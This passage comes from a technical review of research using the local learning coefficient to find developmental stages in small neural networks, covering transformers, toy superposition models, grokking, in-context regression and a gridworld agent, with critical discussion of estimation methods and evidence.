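The second transformer has 51,717 weights and includes the blocks missing from the language model. Each training sequence contains eight examples of one new linear rule. The rule is a vector $\mathbf{t}$ of four random numbers, each input $x$ is four more, and the output is $y = \mathbf{t}\cdot x$ plus noise with a variance of 0.125. The model predicts each $y$ from its input and the preceding examples, so it has to work out the rule from those examples.

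| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predictions shrank almost to zero |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | The model learned to use the examples |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Predictions for unusually large inputs got worse, and weights near the output went to zero |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The loss of weights spread to earlier layers |
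| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing found |

Without any examples, the best guess is zero, because a rule and its opposite are equally likely. The mean square of the model's predictions fell to 0.1 slightly after step 1,000, compared with 4.125 for the outputs it was trained to predict. Hoogland and colleagues also trained models on a limited set of rules whose average is not exactly zero. At their closest, these models' predictions were nearer to the average rule's predictions than to zero, which suggests that in this phase a model learns the best answer that ignores the context. These models had different training settings and, by mistake, lacked one matrix.

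After that the model learned to use the examples, as measured by two versions of the in-context learning score. Four examples without noise would determine the four numbers in the rule, so the first score, the loss on the fourth example minus the loss on the first, measures how well the model finds the rule. The second, the loss on the eighth example minus the loss on the fourth, measures how well it refines its estimate despite the noise. Both scores improved overall between steps 1,000 and 40,000.

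From step 40,000 the loss on ordinary sequences kept falling slightly, but the model got worse at sequences whose inputs had more than three times the usual variance. During the same period, weights in its layer normalisation went to zero. Layer normalisation rescales a vector of activations to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In the last layer normalisation, just before the output, a large fraction of the 64 weights went to zero, so the model came to read its prediction from a few coordinates. Between steps 126,000 and 320,000 the collapse spread, most notably to the layer normalisation before the first attention layer. The training loss did not penalise large weights, so the collapse came from the training process itself.

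### How closely the changes match the boundaries

Every step of a run belongs to some transition, so finding that an ability developed during one is weak evidence for the method. A stricter test is to check whether changes start or finish at the boundaries, for example by counting a match when an event falls within 10 per cent of a boundary's step number. With four boundaries, an event placed at random on a logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 50,000 would then match about one time in eight.

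The boundary at step 900 passes this test best. The bigram score was lowest there, the positional embedding began to matter, and the model started to improve at common sequences. The same three changes happened at that checkpoint in a one-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues also trained, but its LLC curve had an earlier plateau and then fell between steps 400 and 900, which they did not investigate. So the changes came at the end of a fall in the one-layer model, but at a plateau between two rises in the other. Hoogland and colleagues add that the small vocabulary may have made this plateau more prominent, since individual bigrams are much rarer with a larger vocabulary.

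The induction circuit fits the boundaries less neatly, because its parts connected long before it worked. The composition score measures this connection:

$$\frac{\lVert M\,W\rVert}{\lVert M\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert},$$

where $W$ is the matrix that determines what a first-layer head writes, $M$ is the matrix with which a second-layer head decides where to attend, and the bars denote the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The score is high when the second head reads what the first one writes. The later induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near step 900, which is about 5,600 steps before the boundary at which the previous-token scores of the circuit's heads began their main rise and 7,600 before the induction heads' prefix-matching scores rose. Some first-layer heads also gave more attention to the previous token before step 6,500. Someone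 looking for the origin of the circuit would therefore miss it by starting at the boundary before induction heads appear.

Several changes in the regression model's behaviour did not coincide with a boundary. Predictions for unusual inputs shrank rapidly between steps 1,000 and 4,000, then partly recovered until about step 23,000. The score for refining the rule stopped improving around the same time, while the score for finding it improved until the end of training. The LLC estimate rose by 149 over this period without a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the transitions before and after step 40,000 may contain substages.

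Some of the structural changes in this model also began before the boundary they seem to belong to. Layer normalisation weights in earlier layers started to shrink about halfway between steps 1,000 and 40,000. Towards the end of that period, the weights near the output started to collapse, as did one of the five dimensions that the model uses to represent its inputs and outputs. That dimension accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variance at step 1,000, and half that by the end of training. Its collapse began when the rise in the LLC estimate slowed, so the boundary at step 40,000 may be better read as the point where shrinking outweighed growth than as the point where shrinking began.

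Hoogland and colleagues did not identify what changed in the last transition of either model, which leaves two thirds of the language model's training unexplained. The language model's loss fell by 0.34 in that time, almost as much as it fell while the induction heads formed. That is a rise of about 40 per cent in the geometric mean probability given to the correct next token, so the model was clearly still learning. Wang and colleagues later found some of what changed. At step 8,500 a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", and by the end of training a second-layer head had taken over. Another first-layer head's connections to the second layer strengthened sharply towards step 17,000 and weakened as sharply soon after. Hoogland and colleagues did not detect these changes with their measurements, and they say they expect only large-scale changes to appear as separate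 stages in the curve.

### Repeated training runs

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times. The first four transitions appeared in every run of the language model, and all five appeared in every run of the regression model, with very little variation. Wang and colleagues reported runs without a falling transition, which makes the language model result less secure.

The final rise of 3.56 in the regression model's estimated local learning coefficient is within the noise. The fall of 44.1 before it is more than seven times the standard deviation of a difference between two independent estimates, so we can be confident that the estimate fell and then stopped falling by about step 320,000. It is harder to tell from one run whether it then rose or stayed flat. If it stayed flat, development levelled off at step 320,000, and that step is not a boundary between two stages.

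These repetitions test the shape of the LLC curve more than what the boundaries coincide with. Hoogland and colleagues say their interpretations of the stages are specific to the main runs. The heads' roles also varied somewhat, since some runs of the regression model had heads in which each position attended only to itself and the main run had none. A stronger replication would decide in advance what to measure and how close a change must be to a boundary to count as a match, then report how often each change fell at the expected boundary across many runs.

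### Would curvature have found the same boundaries?

The Hessian is the standard alternative to the LLC, and researchers can estimate some of its properties with little compute. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues calculated its trace and largest eigenvalues from 1,024 samples per checkpoint. Only one of the four boundaries was visible in these curves. Curvature and the LLC estimate diverged during the early fall in curvature at about step 20,000, mentioned before, and again at about step 120,000, when curvature began to rise while the LLC estimate kept falling.

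The loss curve showed the stage boundaries better than the Hessian did on this model. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss, so the LLC revealed only two more, at steps 126,000 and 320,000. These later boundaries separate periods in which the loss barely changed, where an additional measurement is most useful.

Wang and colleagues made the comparison on the language model. The full Hessian $H$ of a model this size has about 11 trillion entries, so they estimated its trace without computing the whole matrix. They drew 50 random vectors $v$ whose entries are all 1 or −1 and averaged $v^{\top}Hv$ over them. With more vectors, this average approaches the trace because the contributions from off-diagonal entries cancel. Standard software can calculate $Hv$ directly, using as much computation as a few training steps.

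The trace showed the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at step 6,500. After step 17,000 it kept rising, while the LLC estimate nearly levelled off. Missing the boundary at step 6,500 is only weak evidence against the trace, because that boundary depends on the fall of 1.57, the least certain feature of the LLC curve. The trace was easier to set up than the LLC estimate, which needed careful tuning. The trace's two settings, the number of data samples and the number of random vectors, mainly affected the noise.

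Wang and colleagues tried two related measures. The Fisher information matrix equals the Hessian that the model would have if its own predictions were the true distribution of text, so they had the model generate text at each checkpoint and applied the same method to it. The resulting curve had much the same shape as the Hessian trace but was noisier, partly because each checkpoint needed new text. The rank of the Hessian is closer to the LLC in theory, because half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC, but estimating the rank required choosing a threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. Two ways of choosing the threshold gave different curves, neither of which clearly showed the boundaries, and Wang and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

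They argue that agreement between the trace and the LLC estimate is meaningful because the two use different information. The trace uses second derivatives at a single point, and the sampler uses gradients at many nearby points, so the same mistake is unlikely to affect both. But with a strong pull towards the checkpoint, the LLC estimate partly counts steep directions, as the soft-count formula showed. Both measures would then respond to a change in curvature, so they could agree at steps 900 and 8,500 even if degeneracy in the strict sense had not changed. The disagreements are more informative, especially in the regression model, where the LLC estimate moved in the opposite direction to the curvature for tens of thousands of steps.

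### Transitions in which the estimate falls

When the LLC falls, specifying the network's weights takes less information, although the loss is no worse. Hoogland and colleagues explain how the collapses they observed in the regression model could lower the LLC. If one matrix loses a dimension of its output, the weights in the next matrix that read that dimension stop affecting the result, and each of those weights can lower the LLC by one half. If the next matrix has 64 outputs, one lost dimension would lower the LLC by 32. If an attention head always attends to the same positions and ignores some tokens entirely, the weights that process the ignored tokens may also stop affecting the result.

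A rough calculation shows that the collapse next to the output cannot explain the whole fall in the LLC estimate. The final layer normalisation and the output matrix affect the prediction only through 65 numbers, a weight for each of the 64 coordinates and one constant, so they can contribute at most 32.5 to the LLC. The estimate fell by 56.4 between steps 40,000 and 320,000. If the estimates are roughly on the true scale, much of that fall must come from weights elsewhere, such as those that write to coordinates the output no longer uses.

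These arguments also require the collapsed weights to be exactly zero, but in the trained model they are only small. Hoogland and colleagues expect weights below some threshold to be effectively zero, but they do not know the threshold. They also say that other changes they missed may have contributed to the fall.

The fall in the language model's LLC estimate between steps 6,500 and 8,500 is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that first-layer heads gave up some of the simple token patterns they had memorised and began to support second-layer heads that predict harder ones, such as nested brackets. To test this, they replaced the first-layer heads' output with its average, but only in the input to a particular bracket-matching head in the second layer. This raised the loss on nested brackets from about the point in training they expected, so the second-layer head had come to depend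 on the first layer. However, they date the start of the forgetting to around step 8,500, when the LLC estimate had already stopped falling. The reorganisation may be real without having caused the fall.

Existing theory allows falls like these but doesn't fully explain them. Wang and colleagues call them "entirely consistent with the singular learning process", while Hoogland and colleagues write that current theories of neural network development do not account for them. Both statements can be true, because the free energy formula permits a fall at equal loss but doesn't explain why an ideal Bayesian learner would settle on the more complex solution first. That order must come from some difference between gradient training and Bayesian learning, which nobody has identified. The theory of deep linear networks doesn't explain the falls either, because it describes networks that learn progressively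 more complex approximations of their data.

Wang and colleagues cite a precedent in earlier research on vision networks, where the trace of the Fisher information rose during a first phase of training and fell during a second. Interfering with training during the first phase disproportionately harmed final performance. Researchers have described such falls as forgetting, compression or clean-up, but Wang and colleagues avoid "forgetting" as a technical term because its meaning is unclear.

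### What the evidence says about causes

An earlier version of the paper by Hoogland and colleagues was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and the latest version replaces "Drives" with "and". The weaker title fits the evidence better, since the experiments only observed the two networks and never changed their degeneracy to test the effect. The paper now describes its findings as suggestive evidence of a link and leaves causation to future work.

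The timing is compatible with several explanations. Degeneracy might steer training towards some solutions over others, as the free energy formula suggests. Changes in structure might instead alter the degeneracy as a by-product. When an induction head forms, weights that had little effect on the loss start to matter, so the LLC rises. When a layer normalisation weight goes to zero, other weights stop affecting the loss, so the LLC falls regardless of why that weight went to zero. Changes in both structure and degeneracy could also follow from the order in which gradient descent learns patterns in the data.

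To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change the degeneracy of a solution and check whether a stage comes earlier, later or not at all. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, described earlier, is the closest so far. But they measured which algorithm the networks had learned by the end of training, not when any stage began, and changing the training data may have affected more than the LLC.

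## Tests on other models, from toy networks to reinforcement learning

Plateaus in the LLC curves of the two transformers coincided with some changes inside them but not with others, and nobody knew beforehand when those networks would change. Researchers have also estimated the LLC in systems where the change can be dated by other means, such as the pattern that a tiny network's weights form, accuracy on held-out data, or a complete record of how an agent behaves. These systems let us check whether the estimate moves when the network changes and whether it stays still when the network doesn't. The second check matters just as much to someone choosing checkpoints, but few of the studies do it.

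### Polygons in a tiny network

The toy model of superposition is the eighteen-weight network described earlier, which stores six inputs as arrows in a plane. (Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions.) Plotting the arrows shows what the network has learned, and Chen and colleagues calculated the exact loss of each polygon the arrows can form. A training run whose loss stays at about 0.0687 for a while has very probably reached the pentagon, regardless of the LLC estimate.

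Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples in batches of 20 for 225,000 steps. They started these runs near a square arrangement of arrows, because runs from there tend to pass through several high-loss plateaus. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the Bayesian posterior at 100 examples. The loss fell in steps and the LLC estimate rose in steps, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". The losses at the plateaus matched those they had calculated for the polygons and their variants, and plateaus with a lower loss had higher LLC estimates.

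One of these steps shows that the size of a rise in the LLC is a poor guide to how much the network's behaviour has changed. In the ordinary pentagon, the network outputs zero for the idle sixth input. In a variant that often follows it, the output for that input is always 1/12. This is the input's average value, because each example activates one of the six inputs at a strength between 0 and 1. Outputting the average instead of zero lowers the loss by 1/144, or 0.0069, which is the gap between the calculated losses of 0.06874 and 0.06180. The LLC rises to 8.5 because the idle arrow and its bias can no longer vary freely. The hexagon has the same LLC, although reaching it means rearranging all the arrows.

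The estimates were negative at the most degenerate arrangements, and Chen and colleagues say that fixing this would have required more tuning of the sampler. The order was still right, with more degenerate arrangements getting lower estimates. The researchers used short chains of 500 steps with a $\gamma$ of 1. More importantly for our purposes, they chose the starting points to make transitions likely, so the runs are little evidence about how often the estimate moves without a transition.

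### Runs in which nothing jumps

In May 2026 one researcher reported a less favourable test on the same kind of network. As an independent sign of change, the test used the effective rank of the weight matrix, which measures how evenly the arrows use the two dimensions of the plane. In a clean run, the rank stays near 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00. Only about a quarter of 20 runs with the same settings and different random seeds were clean, and about one in five got stuck in a poor solution. In the clean runs, the LLC estimate was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run.

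This comparison is weak because the jump comes late in training. If the estimate mostly rises during training, it will be higher at any late point than at most randomly chosen points, whether or not there is a jump. A fairer comparison would use estimates from the same training step in runs that didn't jump.

The researcher also varied the sparsity, which is the probability that an input is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, most inputs are active at once, and the network keeps just two features, one for each dimension, with no superposition and no jump. Yet the estimate drifted about three times as much over training as at a sparsity of 0.7, where jumps can occur. The researcher concluded that drift in the estimate is not evidence that a network is forming a circuit, and that the LLC is useful only for confirming findings from other measurements.

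I think the conclusion about drift is right, but it doesn't settle whether plateaus mark stages. A network at a sparsity of 0.3 still goes from random weights to representing two inputs, and the LLC should change as it learns. A test of the boundary rule would look for plateaus in those curves and check whether they fall where nothing happens.

Sparsity also changes the steepness of the loss. Each input is active in 70 per cent of examples at sparsity 0.3 but only 30 per cent at 0.7, so the loss is about 2.3 times as steep in many directions at 0.3. With a strong pull towards the checkpoint, the estimate at 0.3 could be up to 2.3 times as large even if the LLC is the same. Whether this happened depends on the sampler settings, which the researcher does not report.

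The estimate also missed a change that could matter for choosing checkpoints. The features appeared early, at around step 700, with no visible effect on the estimate, which changed only with the late jump in rank. This is one researcher's analysis of one toy network, but it agrees with the transformer results, where the parts of the induction circuit connected thousands of steps before a boundary.

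The effect of steepness also appears in a much simpler model. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted polynomials of increasing degree to 500 data points and estimated the LLC of each fit. A polynomial of degree ten has eleven coefficients, none of them redundant, so its LLC is half that number, 5.5. The estimates were lower than these theoretical values, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval.

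Two different polynomials of degree ten can agree at no more than ten points, so a narrow interval does not make any coefficients redundant, contrary to Lakkapragada's suggestion. (Above degree 499, some coefficients are redundant because there are only 500 data points.) A flat loss is a more likely explanation. The curvature of the loss along the coefficient of $x^{10}$ is proportional to the average of $x^{20}$, which is about a million times smaller for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 than for inputs between −1 and 1. If the sampler stays close to the checkpoint, changes to this coefficient would hardly affect the loss.

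Lakkapragada also trained 60 copies of the toy model of superposition to find out how long transitions take. Lakkapragada identified transitions by smoothing the loss curve and looking for segments that accounted for at least a tenth of the total fall in loss. The fitted relation between waiting time and the change in free energy sloped upward with one way of detecting transitions and downward with another, and Lakkapragada calls the experiment inconclusive.

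### Grokking

Grokking is when a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, as in the modular addition network that Levine describes. Accuracy on held-out examples shows when this happens, and it is a separate measurement from the LLC estimate, which uses only training data.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* follows this process in the quadratic networks described earlier, which learn to add modulo 53. The networks train on 40 per cent of the 2,809 possible sums. The main experiment used 1,024 hidden units and 100 random seeds. In the baseline set-up, each run lasts 100,000 epochs, with a checkpoint every 100. Each estimate used three chains, with an $n\beta$ of 30, a $\gamma$ of 5, a step size of 0.0001, 100 burn-in steps and 600 samples per chain.

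Training accuracy rose to its maximum almost immediately. The LLC estimate climbed to a peak while accuracy on new sums was still poor, then fell as that accuracy rose sharply. Similar curves appeared for other primes, network widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights during training). By the boundary rule, the peak is a stage boundary, and the network generalises in the transition after it. Comparing checkpoints from the peak and the end of the fall would therefore capture the most interesting event of the run, which makes this the method's clearest success outside the transformers.

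The trace of the Hessian has the same peak as the LLC estimate. The researchers estimated the trace with 100 random vectors, and it followed the LLC estimate closely until the end of grokking. After that, accuracy on both training and new examples had stopped changing, but the LLC estimate continued to fall until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise. The researchers interpret this as weight decay still simplifying the network's internal representation and making the remaining directions steeper. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the two curves. Confirming it would require comparing the networks' internal features at the start and end of the late fall in the LLC estimate. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the fall reflects a hidden change or drift in the estimate.

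The theory in the paper doesn't predict the fall either, although the paper describes grokking as a move from a higher LLC to a lower one. For this network, its formulas give an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,000 for the memorising solution, and the 80,896 calculated earlier for the generalising solution. The two formulas are not comparable, because the one for memorisation treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the weights of the second. Predicting the fall would require the LLC of the whole network at the memorising solution, or evidence that the final network uses far fewer distinct hidden units than it has.

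The researchers also measured the severity of grokking as the average gap over the run between accuracy on training examples and on new ones. For example, a network that memorises at once, guesses at random on new sums for 40 per cent of training and is then always right scores about 0.39. Runs that never generalise score zero. Higher learning rates gave less severe grokking and lower peaks in the LLC estimate, and the paper suggests this is because they keep training away from regions with a high LLC. A higher learning rate also moves the weights further in each step, which could by itself shorten the delay before the network generalises, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

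Lakkapragada asked whether free energy can predict the length of the delay between memorising and generalising. The idea is adapted from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction exponentially to an energy. In the version for networks, the delay depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The experiment trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, again using 40 per cent of the sums, and took more than seven days of computing on ordinary processors. Only 168 of the networks generalised. For each of these, Lakkapragada compared the free energy before and after grokking, using LLC estimates from chains of 500 steps with a step size of 0.003 and a $\gamma$ of 5.

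The logarithm of the waiting time trended consistently downward against the change in free energy, but the points scattered widely around the line. Lakkapragada counts the slope as agreement with the hypothesis. The formula as printed, with a positive inverse temperature, gives an upward slope, so at least one sign in the paper must be wrong. One reason to expect a weak relation is that in chemistry the waiting time depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which the energy difference between the start and the end doesn't determine. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier as future work.

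The 332 networks that did not generalise could have been the most useful part of this experiment, as a comparison group with the same architecture and task. The experiment estimated the LLC only for networks that grokked, so it can't show whether the estimate also rises and falls in networks that keep memorising. Estimating the LLC throughout a few dozen of the failed runs would tell us more about false alarms than doing so for another hundred successful ones.

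### Models that generalise first and specialise later

Carroll and colleagues studied a change in the opposite direction. They trained transformers to work out linear rules from examples, as Hoogland and colleagues did with their regression model, but with 16 examples per sequence and eight input numbers per example. The rules came from a fixed set, and they varied its size from 1 to 32,768. They also trained a model whose rules were new every time.

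This task has two good solutions. The general solution, ridge regression, works out the rule from the examples alone, with a small penalty on large coefficients, and works for any rule. The memorised solution averages the rules in the training set, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far. It is more accurate on those rules and poor on others. The loss on new rules therefore indicates which solution a model is closer to, without using the LLC.

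With 16 to 128 rules, the models first moved towards the general solution and then towards the memorised one. The loss on new rules was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 rules, at step 9,200 with 64 and at step 14,700 with 128. Models with 362 rules or more kept the general solution until training ended at step 150,000. Carroll and colleagues also reduced each checkpoint's predictions on 512 sequences to a few main directions of variation, and the paths bent towards the general solution before turning away. A random walk can also produce such curves, so they trusted the bend only because the loss on new rules changed direction at the same time.

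They explain this by the trade-off in the free energy formula. With very few rules, the memorised solution has a lower loss and a lower LLC, so training goes straight to it. As the number of rules grows, memorising them takes a more complex network, and the advantage in loss shrinks because an average over many rules comes close to ridge regression. Training should then reach a simpler, slightly less accurate solution first and move to the memorised one later.

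Estimates at the end of training fitted this account. For models that ended up memorising, the LLC estimate rose with the number of rules, and it passed the estimate for the general solution at around the set size where models began to visit the general solution first. But the estimate levelled off above 32 rules. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that the trained models memorise imperfectly. The sampling chains had also not fully converged at the final checkpoints of the models with few rules. If the loss was still rising in those chains, the estimates are too low, which would exaggerate the trend.

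The theory also predicts that every model with a finite set of rules will eventually switch to memorising, but the models with 362 rules or more did not. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons, including too little capacity, too little training, and networks that become harder to change as training goes on, but they don't reach a firm conclusion.

The LLC estimates made during training are more relevant to finding boundaries. Carroll and colleagues tracked them for every set size, and the model with unlimited rules is a natural control because it has no fixed set to memorise. Its curve had an early plateau and a late fall, as did nearly all the others, so neither feature indicates a switch from a general solution to a memorised one. The researchers suggest that the late fall may come from weights collapsing to zero, as in the smaller regression model.

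At some of the smaller intermediate set sizes, the estimate spiked close to the step at which the loss on new rules was lowest, as the trade-off predicts. At larger sizes the spike was weaker or missing, although the estimate was somewhat higher than in the control. In these runs the switch came close to the general fall or during it. The curve alone did not reveal that the model was abandoning a method that works for any rule, which is among the most important changes a stage boundary could mark. The LLC estimate is one number for the whole network, so a rise in one part can cancel a fall in another.

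A control run made the difference visible here, and it is practical for small models. Each training run took three to four TPU-hours, and its LLC estimates took about one more. Subtracting one run's LLC curve from the other's also removes any drift that the two runs share. A control is harder to find for a language model, because we usually can't remove one ability from the training data and leave everything else the same.

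### Policies in a gridworld

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions, so there is no set of correct answers and no ordinary loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret, which is the difference between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. It proves a version of the free energy formula for this case, provided that no possible sequence of moves does better than the best policy, as when the environment responds predictably to each move. (A policy is the rule that the agent follows to choose its actions.)

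The agent is a mouse that has to find cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, reduced by about 2 per cent for every extra step. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of the training episodes and in a random place in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the agent's regret exactly and inspect its policy in every situation, which gave them a more complete record of behaviour than any of the other studies has.

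They defined each phase by what the agent does, and assigned a checkpoint to a phase if its policy was close enough to that description. The timing of the phases therefore did not depend on the LLC. They then estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each phase for 25 networks with different random seeds.

| Phase | What the agent does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
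| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, and takes the cheese if it can on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The estimate rose quickly at each change of phase while the regret dropped, so the two curves again form opposing staircases. Knowing which stage a checkpoint belongs to can be useful, because an agent from phase 2 does well whenever the cheese is in the corner but has learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

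The estimates are somewhat suspect because regret is bounded. The highest possible reward is 1, so an agent's regret can't exceed 1, whereas a language model's loss has no upper limit. With $n\beta$ set to 1,000, an estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies earned on average 0.33 less than the checkpoint's policy, which is a large part of the maximum reward. If a sampler mostly visits policies that are no better than an arbitrary one, the estimate is $n\beta$ times the gap in regret between an arbitrary policy and the checkpoint. This gap widens whenever the agent improves, so the opposing staircases of falling regret and rising estimates would appear even if degeneracy stayed the same.

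The researchers identify this failure and say they tuned the sampler to avoid it. They ran five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 simulated episodes per step, or 144 million episodes for one checkpoint. Repeating some estimates at a higher $n\beta$ would be a good check. At 10,000, an LLC of 329 would require a regret increase of only 0.033, well below the ceiling.

The timing of the phases depended on the training conditions. The researchers trained 14 or 15 networks in each of twelve conditions, which differed in how often the cheese was in the corner and how strongly the agent preferred early rewards. Agents with a weaker preference for early rewards took longer to leave phase 1, and in some conditions went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. A simple linear formula predicted the step at which phase 2 began to within about 9 per cent. This suggests that the phases are a real feature of training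 in this environment, but a boundary found in one run may be missing from another with slightly different settings.

Phase 3 is the best available test of whether the estimate changes when behaviour doesn't. The estimate fell gradually during this phase in every run, although the policy barely changed. The researchers think training was moving towards simpler representations of the same policy. The late fall after grokking has the same form, and so does the fall in the regression transformers, where weights did collapse. Networks may commonly simplify once they have stopped improving. In the gridworld, however, nobody has yet looked inside the agent to see what became simpler, so a change in the estimate alone is not enough to show that the network's way of solving the task changed.

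The first version of the paper, from January 2026, made the stronger claim that the LLC estimate detects phase changes even in situations where the policies have the same regret. For example, when the cheese is in the top-left corner, the policies of phases 2 and 3 both take a shortest path to it. If the estimate differed there, it would be responding to how the network chooses its moves as well as to how well it performs, which is what finding hidden stages requires. The main text of the revised version, from November 2026, no longer makes this claim, so it is better not to rely on the result until it is published again with details.

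## Estimates for single components and chosen data

A boundary in the whole network's LLC curve shows when something changed but not where. Wang and colleagues estimate the LLC of one part of the network at a time to find which part is changing, and measure the loss on a chosen dataset to find which kind of text the change concerns. They call the results refined LLCs and apply them to the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, which has 16 attention heads.

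### Freezing weights and choosing data

We can split the weights into $v$, the weights of the component we want to study, and $u$, all the others. At the checkpoint these have the values $v^*$ and $u^*$. We also choose a dataset and write $L'$ for the loss on it. Now we keep $u$ fixed and ask how much of the space of $v$ near $v^*$ has a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the checkpoint's:

$$V(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{vol}\{v \text{ near } v^* : L'(u^*, v) - L'(u^*, v^*) < \varepsilon\}.$$

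The refined LLC is the exponent with which this volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. It is weight-refined if $v$ is only part of the weights, data-refined if the dataset differs from the training data, and it can be both. If $v$ includes all the weights and the dataset is the training data, it is the ordinary LLC.

For a weight-refined estimate, the sampler calculates each SGLD step as usual but applies it only to the component's weights. For a data-refined estimate, it draws its batches from the chosen dataset, for both the gradient and the average loss. The estimate is still $n\beta$ times the rise in $L'$. Wang and colleagues used four chains of 200 steps, with $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 200$ and a step size of 0.001.

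The LLCs of a network's components need not add up to the LLC of the whole network. Suppose two components have one weight each, $a$ and $b$, and the loss is $(ab-1)^2$. At $a = b = 1$, freezing $b$ leaves the loss $(a-1)^2$, so the refined LLC of $a$ is 1/2. By symmetry, the refined LLC of $b$ is also 1/2. The LLC of the two together is 1/2, not 1, because the loss is zero along the curve $ab = 1$.

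An attention head in this model has four matrices of 256 × 32 weights, or 32,768 weights in total, so its LLC could in principle be as high as 16,384. However, some changes to the weights never affect the head's output. For example, the head multiplies two of the matrices together, so inserting any invertible 32 × 32 matrix and its inverse between them changes nothing. The same is true of the other two matrices. Together, these symmetries remove 2,048 directions from the count and lower the maximum LLC to 15,360, yet the final estimates ranged from under 20 to about 50. With these settings, the soft-count formula gives weight only to directions whose curvature is around 6.7 or more. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the values are accurate, but they expect the order of the heads to be right.

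### Sixteen heads that grow apart

Wang and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so 1:6 (head 6 of layer 1) is the seventh head of the second layer. To check what the estimates show, they first sorted the heads by function without using the LLC. They replaced each head's output with its average, found the 1,000 tokens in 100,000 texts whose predictions worsened most, and looked for patterns those tokens shared. They also looked at where each head attends.

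Two of the 16 attention heads are previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4), two are induction heads (1:6 and 1:7), and one is a current-token head (0:5), which attends almost entirely to the token it is processing. The other eleven are multigram heads, which memorise common combinations of tokens, either adjacent, as in "Associated Press", or separated, as in "prevent ... from". A few multigram heads specialise in matching brackets and quotation marks. The clearest case is head 1:5, where bracket patterns account for 98 per cent of its tokens.

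The weight-refined curves of the heads in a layer start out similar and then diverge. Heads of the same type have curves of similar height and shape, with turning points at similar times. Wang and colleagues tested this impression with four clustering algorithms, which sort curves into a chosen number of groups by similarity. For each head, they gave the algorithms its estimates on the training data followed by its estimates on computer code.

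With two groups for the second layer, three of the four algorithms separated the induction heads from the rest, and the fourth grouped the two main bracket-matching heads with the induction heads. With three groups for the first layer, two algorithms recovered the three types exactly, and the other two split the multigram heads instead. A random grouping with the right group sizes would match the types with probability 1/28 for the second layer and 1/168 for the first. However, the researchers chose the number of groups by eye, so the agreement is weaker evidence than these probabilities suggest.

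The repeat runs are better evidence because every choice had already been made. Wang and colleagues trained three more models and assigned each model's heads to the groups found in the first model. With two groups per layer, the induction group in the second layer contained exactly the induction heads in all three models. In the first layer, the group for previous-token and current-token heads was correct in two models, but in the third it also included three multigram heads.

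The final estimate also tends to be higher for heads that have memorised more. Among multigram heads, the number of different patterns a head had learned explained 78 per cent of the variation in final estimates in the first layer and 81 per cent in the second, though these correlations are based on only five and six heads. They fit the interpretation of the LLC as the amount of information needed to specify the weights, since a list of phrases takes more information to specify than a rule such as "copy what followed last time".

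The head curves also give evidence for the least certain boundary in the whole-model curve, the peak at step 6,500. The whole-model estimate fell after that step in only some runs, but the estimates for the multigram heads began to fall at about that step in all four models, so something seems to change there. Where the whole-model estimate did not fall, rising estimates elsewhere in the network may hide the change.

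### Two induction heads that form at different times

At the end of training, heads 1:6 and 1:7 have nearly identical estimates on the training data, which give no sign that the heads do different jobs, but their estimates on code differ. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so induction is especially useful for predicting it, while many of the phrases that multigram heads have memorised are rare in it. Wang and colleagues therefore expected induction heads to have higher estimates on code than on the training data, and heads that had memorised phrases from ordinary prose to have lower ones. Both predictions held. Head 1:6 also had a much higher estimate on code than head 1:7, which suggested that it had specialised in the repetitions typical of code.

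The researchers tested this by removing each head and checking which predictions got worse. The examples that depended on head 1:6 had more punctuation and special characters, while those that depended on head 1:7 read more like ordinary language. This supports the prediction, although the evidence rests partly on the researchers' reading of examples.

The two heads also formed at different times. On code, the curve of 1:7 reaches its steepest point and its peak several thousand steps before the curve of 1:6. To check the timing, Wang and colleagues used the same in-context learning score as Hoogland and colleagues, which falls as a model makes more use of context. When they removed 1:7, so that any remaining induction had to come from 1:6, the score fell at about the time the curve of 1:6 peaked. When they removed 1:6, it fell when the curve of 1:7 peaked. They then sampled the weights of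 both heads together, and the joint curve peaked when the score of the intact model stopped falling.

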